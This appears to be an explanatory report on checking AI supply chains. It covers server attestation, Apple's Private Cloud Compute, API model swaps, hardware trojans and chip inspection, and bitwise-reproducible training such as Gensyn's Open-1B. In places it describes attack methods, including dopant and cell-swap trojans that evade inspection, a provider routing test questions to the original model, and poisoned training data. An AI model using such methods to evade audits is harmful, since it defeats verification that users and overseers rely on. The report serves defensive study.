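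The risk from this attack therefore depends on who might carry it out. A network intruder cannot attach a device to the memory. A large cloud company could, but it would need willing staff and would risk its business if discovered. A small operator in an unknown location, or a state with access to the building, faces fewer obstacles. Vendors can revoke the certificate of a stolen key once they know about the theft, but an attacker who owns the server has no reason to report it.

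### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A customer learns more from an approved measurement if outsiders can examine the software it represents. Apple built Private Cloud Compute around this idea. The service uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac.

Apple enters the measurement of every production release in a transparency log and publishes the software. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that users' devices will send data only to servers that can prove they are running publicly listed software. If Apple, or someone who had taken over its servers, installed an unlisted version, the devices would refuse to send data to the servers running it.

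Even a software version meant for one person would need its own log entry. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that attackers not be able to single out particular users. It rules out any interface that would let Apple's own staff bypass the privacy protections or load additional software onto a running server. The ban on loading software makes a start-up measurement more informative later on, though it can't prevent an attacker from exploiting a flaw in the approved software.

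Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after it enters the log, or until the relevant software updates are available if that is sooner. A harmful release could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could read it, although its log entry would remain.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download the programs in each release, check the log's consistency, run a release in a virtual machine, and modify it to study how it behaves. The virtual machine uses an adapted kernel and start-up process, so it is not an exact copy of a server. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover.

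Outsiders can't rebuild the releases, however, because Apple has published the source code of only some components, under a licence that limits its use. A researcher can confirm that a server attests to running a specific program and can study its machine code, but can't confirm that the program was built from the source Apple's engineers reviewed. Machine code is slow to read, and a carefully hidden backdoor might escape notice. Still, the researcher can inspect much more than a buyer of NVIDIA's GPUs can, since the firmware behind NVIDIA's baselines is closed.

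Apple still controls the hardware root of trust. It designs the chips and issues the certificates that identify each server, so a false certificate would undermine the other checks. For Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over the system that prepares servers for use, covering the year to April 2026. Such an audit tests whether a company follows its own procedures. Users can't repeat it, so they have to trust the result.

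In June 2026, a developer on Apple's forum cited reports that Private Cloud Compute now extends to NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centres, and asked whether the original guarantees still hold (*Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*). If the reports are right, users would depend on NVIDIA's keys and baselines as well as Apple's, and on the physical security of buildings that Apple does not run.

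### Models behind an API

Most people who use a closed model reach it through an API, an interface that accepts requests over the internet. The encrypted connection shows that they have reached the provider's web address, but not which weights produced the answer, whether the provider has quantised them, or what instructions the provider added to the request.

Users can test the model's behaviour. A fall in accuracy as large as the one Cesarano and Monperrus cite for GPT-4 would stand out in a test of 100 questions. Smaller changes are harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the provider switches to a cheaper version that answers 78%. If a user draws 500 fresh questions before and after the change, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce a two-point fall. To reduce the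 standard error to one point, the user would need about 3,200 questions each time.

Even a clear change in the score doesn't show whether the cause was new weights, new instructions or a different way of choosing words. A provider could also cheat by recognising the test questions and sending them to the original model, and a backdoor could leave the score unchanged.

Attestation could give users much better evidence without requiring the provider to publish its weights. The provider would run the model in a confidential virtual machine that measures the program and the weights file. Users would not learn anything about the weights from the file's digest, but they could see whether it had changed since last week. They could also compare it with the digest in an independent evaluator's report to check that they were using the model the evaluator tested.

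Such a check would be useful only if the report included the key that encrypts the user's request and somebody outside the provider examined the measured program. Without the key in the report, the provider could obtain a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. The outside examiner would need to confirm that the program used the weights it had hashed and did not pass requests elsewhere. Users of an ordinary API get neither the report nor the program, so they have to trust the provider about which model they are using.

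### The Weight Custody Manifest

Model developers have the opposite worry when a customer wants to run the weights on its own servers. A contract may forbid copying the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce it once they have left its data centre. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a proposed standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest.

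*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a procedure in which the developer delivers encrypted weights and sets conditions for unlocking them. To load the model, the customer's server requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The server's processor, and its GPU if the conditions require it, then produce attestation reports that tie together the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary encryption key. The broker checks the certificates, signatures and freshness. It releases the weights' decryption key only if everything matches, and encrypts that key so that only this software on this machine can use it. The developer can withdraw access later, but this can't recover a copy that somebody has already taken.

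OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which is useful evidence that the kit corresponds to its source.

The public demonstration establishes much less, because it runs the broker and the protected software together in one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in its test suite pass, but they test the protocol's logic against made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. Passing them shows that the code follows the specification. Finding out whether a particular customer's hardware would keep the weights secret requires a separate test on that hardware.

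Pogorelec also points out that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still inside the chip or an attacker has extracted it. OPAQUE refers to the research on physical attacks but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. This gap is especially serious for this standard because customers who insist on running a model on their own servers also have physical access to them.

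## Physical inspection of chips and boards

A GPU altered at the factory could still receive a genuine certificate, because a chip's attestation key does not show that the circuits around it are unaltered. Learning which circuits the factory etched into the silicon requires examining the chip itself.

Hardware designer Andrew Huang's Bunnie Studios essay *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* points out that there is no "hardware hash function" that lets users confirm their chip matches one an expert has examined. The most detailed inspections also destroy the chip, so they cannot be used to check a chip that will go into service.

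The markings on a chip are a poor substitute for physical inspection. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes investigating a faulty batch of microSD cards by dissolving their packages in acid. All the cards were labelled as the same 2-gigabyte Kingston product, but the chips inside varied widely, and he suspected that some cards came from unauthorised production runs.

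### How a trojan could enter

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that adds or removes a function or makes the chip less reliable. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) lists stages at which an attacker could insert one, from the first design work to shipping. Inspectors mainly look for trojans by comparing the chip with its layout, the digital drawing that the designer sends to the foundry.

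| Stage | Possible change | Would a comparison with the layout reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An employee or compromised design software adds a hidden circuit | No, because the layout contains it |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | A supplier hides a function in a block it sells to the designer | No, because the layout contains it |
| Mask making | Someone alters the layout file or the masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer | Usually |
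| Fabrication | Someone at the foundry changes the chemical treatment of the silicon | Only with special imaging |
| Packaging | Someone substitutes a die (the piece of silicon inside a package) or weakens the wiring between dies | Only if the inspection covers that die or wiring |
| Board assembly and shipping | Someone replaces a chip or adds one | Only for a replaced chip, since an added one calls for a check of the board |

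Some of these changes need only one person. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee or intruder only has to edit the layout file, because the factory will process the altered file as usual. Huang's essay describes an even simpler route, in which an attacker buys a product, tampers with it and returns it in its original box for the shop to resell.

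In 2013, Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan outside academic research. There have been public accusations of implanted chips since then, but the best evidence on detection still comes from researchers who planted their own trojans.

### X-rays and electrical tests

An X-ray of a circuit board shows its wiring and solder joints, and an inspector can find added components by comparing the image with one of a good board. Ordinary X-rays show much less inside a chip because silicon barely blocks them. According to Huang, they reveal the size of the die and the position of the wires attached to it, but little about its transistors, so a substitute chip with a die of the same size could look identical.

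AI processors are harder to X-ray because their packages crowd several dies and dense wiring into a small space. *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025), a conference paper on such packages, deals with trojans that exploit electromigration, the gradual movement of metal in a wire that carries a high current. A saboteur could use it to make a connection fail early without adding a component that an X-ray would show.

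Electrical tests feed inputs to a chip and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Factories use them to find manufacturing defects, which usually don't depend on one rare input. But a trojan can be designed to act only when a particular 64-bit number appears, and a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that needs no trigger for the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use the generator to create secret keys, and it derives its output from two 128-bit random numbers. The trojan fixes every bit of one number and all but 32 bits of the other, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker who knows the fixed bits to try them all. The output still passed a standard set of randomness tests. The chip's built-in self-test did not detect the trojan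 either, because it compares only a short checksum of the output with a stored value, and the altered output gave the right checksum.

Testers can also compare a chip's side channels, such as its power use or timing, with those of a trusted chip. This can reveal a trojan that never changes an output. In another design, Becker and colleagues altered the power use of two gates in an encryption circuit. The circuit still computed the right answers, but an altered gate used almost twice as much energy as before for two of the eight possible inputs, and an attacker who measured the chip's power use could work out the secret key.

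Side-channel comparison needs a trojan-free reference chip, and Becker and colleagues ask where a tester would get one. Even with such a chip, a difference in two gates would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation between chips with billions of transistors.

### Infrared imaging

Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Huang used this to photograph chips through the back, using a digital camera with its infrared filter removed. He lit the chips with 1,070-nanometre LEDs, and the camera recorded the light reflected by the lowest layers of metal. The chips stayed on their circuit boards, and the method should not damage them because it only shines light on them.

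Huang's sharpest image has a scale of about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for the wavelength he uses. A typical logic gate from a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so individual gates blur together. Memory blocks and other large structures are clear, and Huang expects to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns even on processes below 10 nanometres. The method can therefore rule out a large additional circuit, but not a swapped gate.

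Huang proposes combining the images with self-tests. A trojan could detect a self-test and supply the right answers, but if the test draws on enough of the chip's internal state, the circuit needed to fake them becomes large enough to see in the images. He estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres and that smaller processes would need more. This estimate comes from a rough calculation rather than a trial against a planted trojan.

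The method works only with packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed. Flip-chip packages, the usual kind for GPUs, can do this, but an operator would first have to remove the cooling plate. Chipmakers are starting to run power wiring across the back of the silicon, which would block the view.

### Electron microscopy and the 2023 study

To see single gates, a laboratory grinds or etches the chip down to its transistors and scans it with an electron microscope. Software joins the images and compares them with the layout. This is manageable because designers build most logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one function. The layout shows which type of cell belongs at each position, so the software only has to check whether the imaged cell looks like that type. It relies mainly on the vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots.

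The best-known trial of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues published in 2023. They took four chips, each made with a smaller process than the last, and changed the layouts so they no longer matched the chips. A detection team then had to find the differences. Some changes affected filler cells, which occupy otherwise empty space. Six others per chip swapped one working cell for another of the same size. Dorschel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2023 study, compare its results for the swapped cells with those of their own newer method.

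| Process | Swapped cells | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 6 | 136 | 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 6 | 91 |

The 2023 team found 21 of the 24 swaps, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Its method also raised 496 false alarms, each of which an analyst would have to check. The newer method found every swap by comparing only the positions of the vias, but it did badly on the 65-nanometre images, where it misidentified bright specks as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods because they fail for different reasons.

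The analysis needs little computing power or labour. For the 28-nanometre chip, the 2026 method took about a day on a laptop, plus two to four hours of an analyst's time, and Dorschel and colleagues say the 2023 method had a similar running time. Most of the expense is in the microscopes and the long hours of preparing and imaging the chip. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times of about two minutes to almost 31 days for a 130-nanometre chip 1.5 millimetres square, depending on the microscope's settings. At the slowest rate, a die of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of NVIDIA's H100, would take one microscope about 30 years to image. A laboratory could use faster settings or more microscopes, but the H100's much smaller transistors also require finer images.

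### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues tested whether the misses at 28 nanometres came from poor images or from the cells themselves. They combined images of up to 50 copies of each cell to remove noise, then scored the similarity of every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. A score of 1 meant the two via patterns were identical.

Five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre library scored 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. The closest pair at 65 nanometres scored 0.97. Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites. For example, an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. Better images of the same kind would not help distinguish cells whose vias are in the same places.

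A few such swaps can do serious damage. Dorschel and colleagues altered layouts of Ibex, an open-source processor, so that two swapped cells at 28 nanometres, or three at 65, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, allowing any program to read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered processors, but the 2023 images already showed what nearly all the cells would look like. This trojan is crude because the first program to attempt a forbidden operation would expose it. A trojan that stayed inactive until triggered would need many more swaps.

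Designers can defend against this before manufacture with little increase in chip area or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the Ibex design from using the nine cell types in the five 28-nanometre pairs, its area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

### Processes used for AI chips

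Current AI accelerators are made on processes with names such as 5 or 3 nanometres, well below the 2023 study's smallest, 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become still harder to tell apart as they shrink. The cells' average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre one. Only one library showed this increase, so the prediction needs testing on newer ones.

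Work on newer processes has concentrated on preventing trojans and on sharper imaging. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 chip designers tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts before manufacture, while three attackers tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit, so carefully designed chips still need inspection.

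The sharpest images of whole circuits come from ptychography. Researchers move a sample through an X-ray beam in small overlapping steps, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the scattered X-rays. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip made with a 7-nanometre process. The X-rays came from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

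A laboratory can X-ray a chip without stripping it layer by layer, but for the image Fattaruso describes in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, the researchers destroyed the chip by cutting out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide. Fattaruso writes that collecting the data took 40 hours and could in theory take one. An 800-square-millimetre die contains about 32 million pieces of that size, so imaging them all would take more than 3,600 years even at an hour each. The same group has imaged a 16-nanometre chip without cutting out a sample, but at a coarser resolution of 18.9 nanometres. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection and propose ways to speed them up.

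### Changes to the doping

Some trojans leave all wires and cell outlines as they are in the layout. Chipmakers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to make the two types of material (p and n) used in transistors. Becker and colleagues showed that swapping the dopants in a few places can make an inverter, a logic gate that normally reverses its input, always output 1. The metal, the transistors' outlines and the transistors' gate material stay the same. The random-number trojan uses the same technique. Becker and colleagues concluded that such changes were extremely difficult to detect with optical methods.

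In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed that changes to a chip's doping can be detected. They examined a chip that used doping to hide its functions as a protection against copying, and removed its layers down to the contacts, the metal plugs that touch the transistors. Under an electron microscope, contacts look brighter or darker depending on the doping beneath them, and they could distinguish all four possible combinations. This took up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer requires.

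Huang wrote in 2023 that changes to doping would escape most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy. Sugawara and colleagues' measurements are better evidence because they tested the claim on a real chip. But a routine inspection may not find such a change. Dorschel and colleagues left dopant imaging out of their study because they expected uniformly good images of a whole die to be costly and difficult to obtain.

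### How many chips to examine

A buyer who has to destroy chips to examine them can only take a sample. Suppose the buyer has *N* chips, of which *m* are altered, and picks *k* at random. The chance that the sample contains no altered chip is

C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The upper term counts the samples that contain only good chips, and the lower term counts all possible samples. With five chips, one of them altered, a buyer who examines two has ten possible samples. Six of these miss the altered chip, so the chance of missing it is 60%.

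Suppose a buyer examines 300 chips from an order of 10,000. If 100 chips are altered, the chance of missing all of them is about 4.7%. With 10 altered chips it is about 74%, and with one it is 97%. To have a 95% chance of finding a single altered chip, the buyer would have to examine, and so destroy, 9,500 chips. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against mass tampering but a very weak one against an implant meant for a particular server. At an assumed price of $30,000 per GPU, the 300 samples alone would cost $9 million.

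These figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If the trojan consists of swaps between identical-looking cells, the laboratory will pass every altered chip, and a larger sample won't help. The buyer also has to choose the sample at random from the delivered chips. If the vendor selects it at the factory, the inspection won't detect chips replaced in transit.

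### The layout as a reference

A buyer with enough money and chips still needs the layout, which chip designers treat as a trade secret. The 2023 study released its layouts only in anonymised form. NVIDIA does not publish the layouts of its GPUs, so an outside comparison would need NVIDIA's cooperation. The buyer would then have to trust that the layout NVIDIA supplied was the one it sent to the foundry.

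An inspector who doesn't have the chip's layout can compare two chips of the same model. This works if only one of them is altered, but chips made from the same altered masks will match. Huang hopes that hardware enthusiasts will build a shared database of chip images, which could help buyers spot counterfeits and unannounced revisions. But if the first images came from altered chips, the alteration would be recorded as normal, as it would in a baseline measured on altered servers.

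Huang's earlier essay argues that publishing the layout would not be enough either, because users have no practical way to compare a billion-transistor processor with it. He therefore regards open hardware as no more trustworthy than closed hardware, and prefers devices simple enough to check. Betrusted, his handheld device for private messages, has a keyboard that users can inspect by holding it up to a light. Its processor runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can configure. Because they can place that logic at random, an attacker can't know in advance which part of the chip to alter. This approach is much better suited to a small device that guards keys than to a GPU with tens of billions of transistors.

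Comparison with a genuine layout also cannot detect a trojan that was part of the design. Dorschel and colleagues assume, as the 2023 study did, that the finished design is clean. They exclude dishonest employees, subverted design software and malicious design blocks bought from suppliers. If a supplier hides a circuit in a block that NVIDIA buys, the circuit appears in the layout, the foundry reproduces it, and the images of the chip match the layout, much as a reproducible build reproduces a backdoor in the source code. Finding the circuit would require examining the design itself, and for a closed chip only the vendor can give access to it.

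## Reproducible training of model weights

Model weights are easier to compare than chips because a computer can hash the whole file. If a developer published its training data and code, an auditor could in principle retrain the model and compare digests, as rebuilders do with ordinary software, but the retrained weights almost never match, even when everybody is honest. In September 2026, Gensyn, a company that wants to run AI training on a network of untrusted GPUs, released a language model designed to avoid this problem. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox et al., 2026) describes how outsiders can repeat any step of the model's training and get exactly the same result.

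### Rounding and the order of addition

Training consists of many thousands of steps. In each one, the model processes a batch of text, the program computes a gradient (how the model's error would change if each weight changed slightly), and an optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Most of this work is multiplying and adding floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so the computer rounds most results.

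Because of this rounding, the order of addition matters. The common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the whole number between them. If a = 16,777,216 and b = c = 1, then

(a + b) + c = 16,777,216

a + (b + c) = 16,777,218

In the first sum, rounding removes each 1 as soon as the computer adds it. In the second, the computer adds the 1s together first, and their total, 2, is large enough that rounding doesn't remove it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives a less extreme example. Adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two different orders gives two nearly equal 32-bit results, but rounding to 16 bits turns one into 23.375 and the other into 23.390625.

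Matrix multiplications in a language model involve sums of thousands of products. A GPU divides each sum among many small processing units and then combines the partial sums. GPU models differ in the number and size of these units, so they add in different orders. Even one GPU can give different results on two runs, because the order may depend on which memory request finishes first. In a cluster, the GPUs also add their gradients together, and the communication software chooses an order that suits the number of machines and the connections between them.

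Each difference is tiny, but the next step starts from slightly different weights, so the differences grow. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same model on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software and random seed with deterministic settings switched on, and the weights still diverged. Models trained this way can have similar overall accuracy but answer individual questions very differently.

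### Other differences between machines

Some processors compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. On a toy machine with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 with a single rounding, but 0 if the machine first rounds the product from 1.0201 to 1.02. Compilers choose different methods for different hardware. Apple's GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to zero as exactly zero, whereas NVIDIA's keep them by default.

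Training programs use random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data. The same seed can produce different numbers on different hardware, because CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each have their own generator.

The number of GPUs can change the order of the training data as well. Conventional data-loading programs give each GPU its own share of the files and its own random number generator. A developer with 48 GPUs and an auditor with one would therefore train on different batches, even if they had the same files.

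### What a mismatch shows

Suppose a developer publishes a model whose digest begins 8c31, and an auditor who retrains it from the published data gets a digest beginning 47d0. Rounding would explain the difference if the developer was honest, but the digests would also differ if the developer had secretly added a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor. A mismatch was almost certain in either case, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

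Cesarano and Monperrus therefore concluded in April 2026 that for trained weights "a hash mismatch proves nothing". They recommend comparing digests for the repeatable steps, such as data preparation and quantisation, and relying on evidence about the procedure only for training. Their argument still applies to nearly all published models, including those whose developers release all their data and code. However, Gensyn's results contradict their claim that training is inherently non-reproducible.

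Checking that two sets of weights are close is a poor substitute for checking that they are identical. A 2021 scheme called proof of learning checked for closeness, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several later studies showing that a cheat could forge the evidence. A tolerance wide enough to accept harmless rounding differences would also accept a small deliberate change.

### Determinism and reproducibility

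A computation is deterministic if the same machine with the same software always gives the same result. It is bitwise reproducible if different kinds of hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and a CPU, also give results that are identical down to the last bit. The deterministic settings in common AI software are designed only to make computations deterministic, not bitwise reproducible.

Determinism is enough for an audit if the auditor can get the same type of GPU, in the same arrangement, with the same software. Large developers have achieved it. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google could resume training PaLM, a model with up to 540 billion parameters, from any checkpoint and get identical results, but had to control the whole hardware and software stack to do so. Zhou and colleagues, who built a debugging system for training at ByteDance, warn that the standard deterministic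 settings do not remove every source of variation and that a single library upgrade can break exact repetition.

Making training deterministic can add little overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that it added between 1.6% and 8.2% when training a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs. Most of the overhead came from computing gradients for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another.

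That range is too optimistic for many larger models, because their developers often split a single layer's calculations across several GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that, for large transfers between GPUs that split layers this way, deterministic settings reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. They propose writing custom communication software to avoid this loss. Until someone does, their estimate of 2% to 10% for a model with 405 billion parameters applies only to runs that do not split layers.

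### Repeating training on different GPUs

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to use a different type of GPU from the developer's. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round the intermediate results, which removes most small differences. Two nearly equal results can still round to different values if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

For example, suppose they round to whole numbers. The developer's GPU computes 2.499 and the auditor's computes 2.501, so one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. To prevent this, the developer records "down", and the auditor copies that choice and also gets 2. But copying can cause a mismatch when a result is very close to a whole number. If the developer gets 3.001 and rounds it down to 3, an auditor who gets 2.999 and copies "down" would get 2. The developer therefore records nothing in these cases, and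 the auditor rounds normally.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The auditor has to repeat the whole training run. If the final digests differ, the two parties use binary search to find the first saved digest on which they disagree, so a judge only has to examine that part of the run.

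RepOps, Gensyn's library of mathematical operations, makes different hardware do the arithmetic in the same order, so no rounding record is needed. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) combines RepOps with a way to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee asks for digests of their intermediate states. In a job of 8,000 steps, 20 evenly spaced digests narrow the dispute to 400 steps. The providers then rerun those steps and supply 20 more digests, which narrow it to 20 steps, and another round identifies the disputed step. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation on which the providers disagree and recomputes only that one, which takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

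The client gets the correct result as long as one provider is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result. The client also has to pay for the job at least twice, so Verde is more useful to someone commissioning a model than to someone who receives a finished one from a single developer.

### Open-1B

Gensyn's Open-1B model is meant to be checkable after training by people who had no part in the original run. Gensyn trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens (fragments of text) in 80,957 steps, using six servers with eight H100 GPUs each. The run took 29.5 days, of which 27.8 were spent training. Gensyn released the weights, dataset and training code, along with digests for individual steps and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Its audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips and ordinary processors.

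RepOps performs every sum in a fixed order, even on hardware where another order would be faster. It always rounds the results of multiplication and addition separately. Because Apple's GPUs replace numbers very close to zero with zero, RepOps does the same everywhere. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the millionth number is the same however a machine divides its work.

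An average of six numbers can differ in its last bit between a CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, because the CPU divides by six directly while the GPU multiplies by a rounded version of one-sixth. Open-1B's training and audit programs avoid this difference by multiplying by the same stored fraction.

The training data forms a single sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long. The sequence depends on the dataset and a seed of 42, but not on the number of GPUs. With four GPUs, the first takes windows 0, 4, 8 and so on; with two, it takes windows 0, 2, 4 and so on. Each step uses the same windows in both cases, so an auditor with one device can reconstruct the batches that 48 GPUs shared.

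At every step, the training program computes digests of the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state (running averages based on past gradients). These digests let auditors compare their results with Gensyn's at each step rather than only at checkpoints.

### Replaying one step

To check training step 5,001, for example, an auditor would download the checkpoint saved after step 5,000, compute its digest and compare it with the published one. The checkpoint must include the optimizer state and the current position in the data as well as the weights, because the next update depends on all three. At the precision Gensyn used, the weights and optimizer state take up about 16 gigabytes.

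The audit program then reads the 1,152 windows that belong to step 5,001. In the original run, each GPU processed 24 of them, in six groups of four. The auditor's device does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, adding the gradients in the cluster's order. After every eight GPUs, it has the total for one server. It adds the totals for the first and second servers, then those for the third and fourth, combines those two sums, and finally adds the combined total for the fifth and sixth. The optimizer uses the resulting average to update the weights. The program hashes the new state, and the auditor compares the digest with the one Gensyn published for step 5,001.

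Donaghy and colleagues don't spell out how an auditor should get the starting state for a step between checkpoints. To check step 5,038, she could replay the 37 steps between it and the preceding checkpoint. Alternatively, another auditor who had already replayed them could send her the state, and she could compare its digest with the published one. Without such help, an auditor who picked a step at random would have to replay about 50 steps on average. Assigning each auditor the 100 steps between two checkpoints would be more efficient.

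Auditing the whole run would take one person too long. If a single H100 runs at an eighth of the speed Gensyn measured for a server with eight of them, a typical step would take about 15 minutes, a block of 100 steps about a day, and the full run about 2.4 years. A home computer would need much longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each check different steps.

A match shows that the published state after step 5,001 follows from the published state before it. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so auditors who matched every step, beginning with the initial weights, would know that the final weights follow from the stated data and program. Establishing this correspondence for a set of weights is usually impossible.

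A mismatch would also be informative, but it would not prove fraud. Zhou and colleagues' system found 21 machines at ByteDance whose hardware was silently producing wrong results, although all had passed the manufacturers' health checks. If a machine like that had corrupted a step in the original run, that step would fail every replay even if the developer was honest. As with ordinary rebuilds, a second auditor could help show whether the fault was in the first auditor's machine.

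### The cost of exact repetition

| What the researchers compared | Hardware | Cost relative to ordinary training or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training of a Llama model with seven billion parameters (Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues) | Eight H100s | 1.6% to 8.2% more |
| RepOps for large matrix multiplications (Arun and colleagues) | Various GPUs | Less than 30% more |
| RepOps for Llama-3.1-1B (Arun and colleagues) | One A100 | About 60% more |
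| Open-1B's 8-bit program against 16-bit PyTorch (Donaghy and colleagues) | 48 H100s | 5.2 times as long |
| Open-1B's 8-bit program against 16-bit PyTorch (Donaghy and colleagues) | Eight H100s | 6.8 times as long |
| RepOps in 16 bits against 16-bit PyTorch (Donaghy and colleagues) | Eight H100s | 12.2 times as long |

Bitwise reproducibility adds far more overhead than determinism in these tests. The table's lower figures for RepOps come from Gensyn's earlier work on an older GPU. Donaghy and colleagues compared Open-1B with a carefully optimised version of PyTorch on H100s, which may explain much of the difference.

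The 5.2 and 6.8 figures understate the overhead of reproducibility itself, because Open-1B did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers while the PyTorch version used 16-bit floating-point numbers. Integers suit reproducible training because their sums are exact in any order, as long as the totals fit in the available space. When both programs used 16-bit numbers, the gap on one server grew to a factor of 12.2.

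These comparisons exclude the time Gensyn spent computing digests at every step, which was about six seconds per step, or a fifth of the running time on six servers. With that time included, the six-server throughput was about 6.7 times lower than PyTorch's. At the speed Gensyn measured, PyTorch could have processed the same 400 billion tokens in about four days. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by moving the hashing onto the GPUs.

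The gap is smaller on six servers than on one, mainly because PyTorch lost a larger share of its speed to the cluster's slow network. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to the one-server figure.

Gensyn also accepted a weaker model. The 8-bit version finished with a noticeably higher training error than a 16-bit PyTorch version trained on the same data. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model trained on ten times as much text. Donaghy and colleagues attribute this result partly to the overhead of reproducibility, which limited how much they could train the model.

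Companies training the largest models are unlikely to accept such costs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that verification must add less than 10% to costs to make economic sense at that scale. They cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, which took roughly 10,000 times as much computation as Open-1B. Making a $100 million run take five times as long on the same machines would add about $400 million. Determinism costs much less, but an auditor would then need access to the same kind of cluster.

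### Outside audits and access to RepOps

Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have audited, so their paper supports the claim that people can check the run, but not that they have done so. Gensyn itself repeated some steps because training stopped several times and restarted from saved checkpoints, and engineers compared the digests of those steps. The comparison is useful evidence of determinism on Gensyn's cluster, but it doesn't test whether a Mac or an ordinary processor would give the same result.

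The paper also overstates what the published digests prove when it says that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. A dishonest developer could compute digests for a false history just as easily, so the digests become evidence only when somebody replays the steps.

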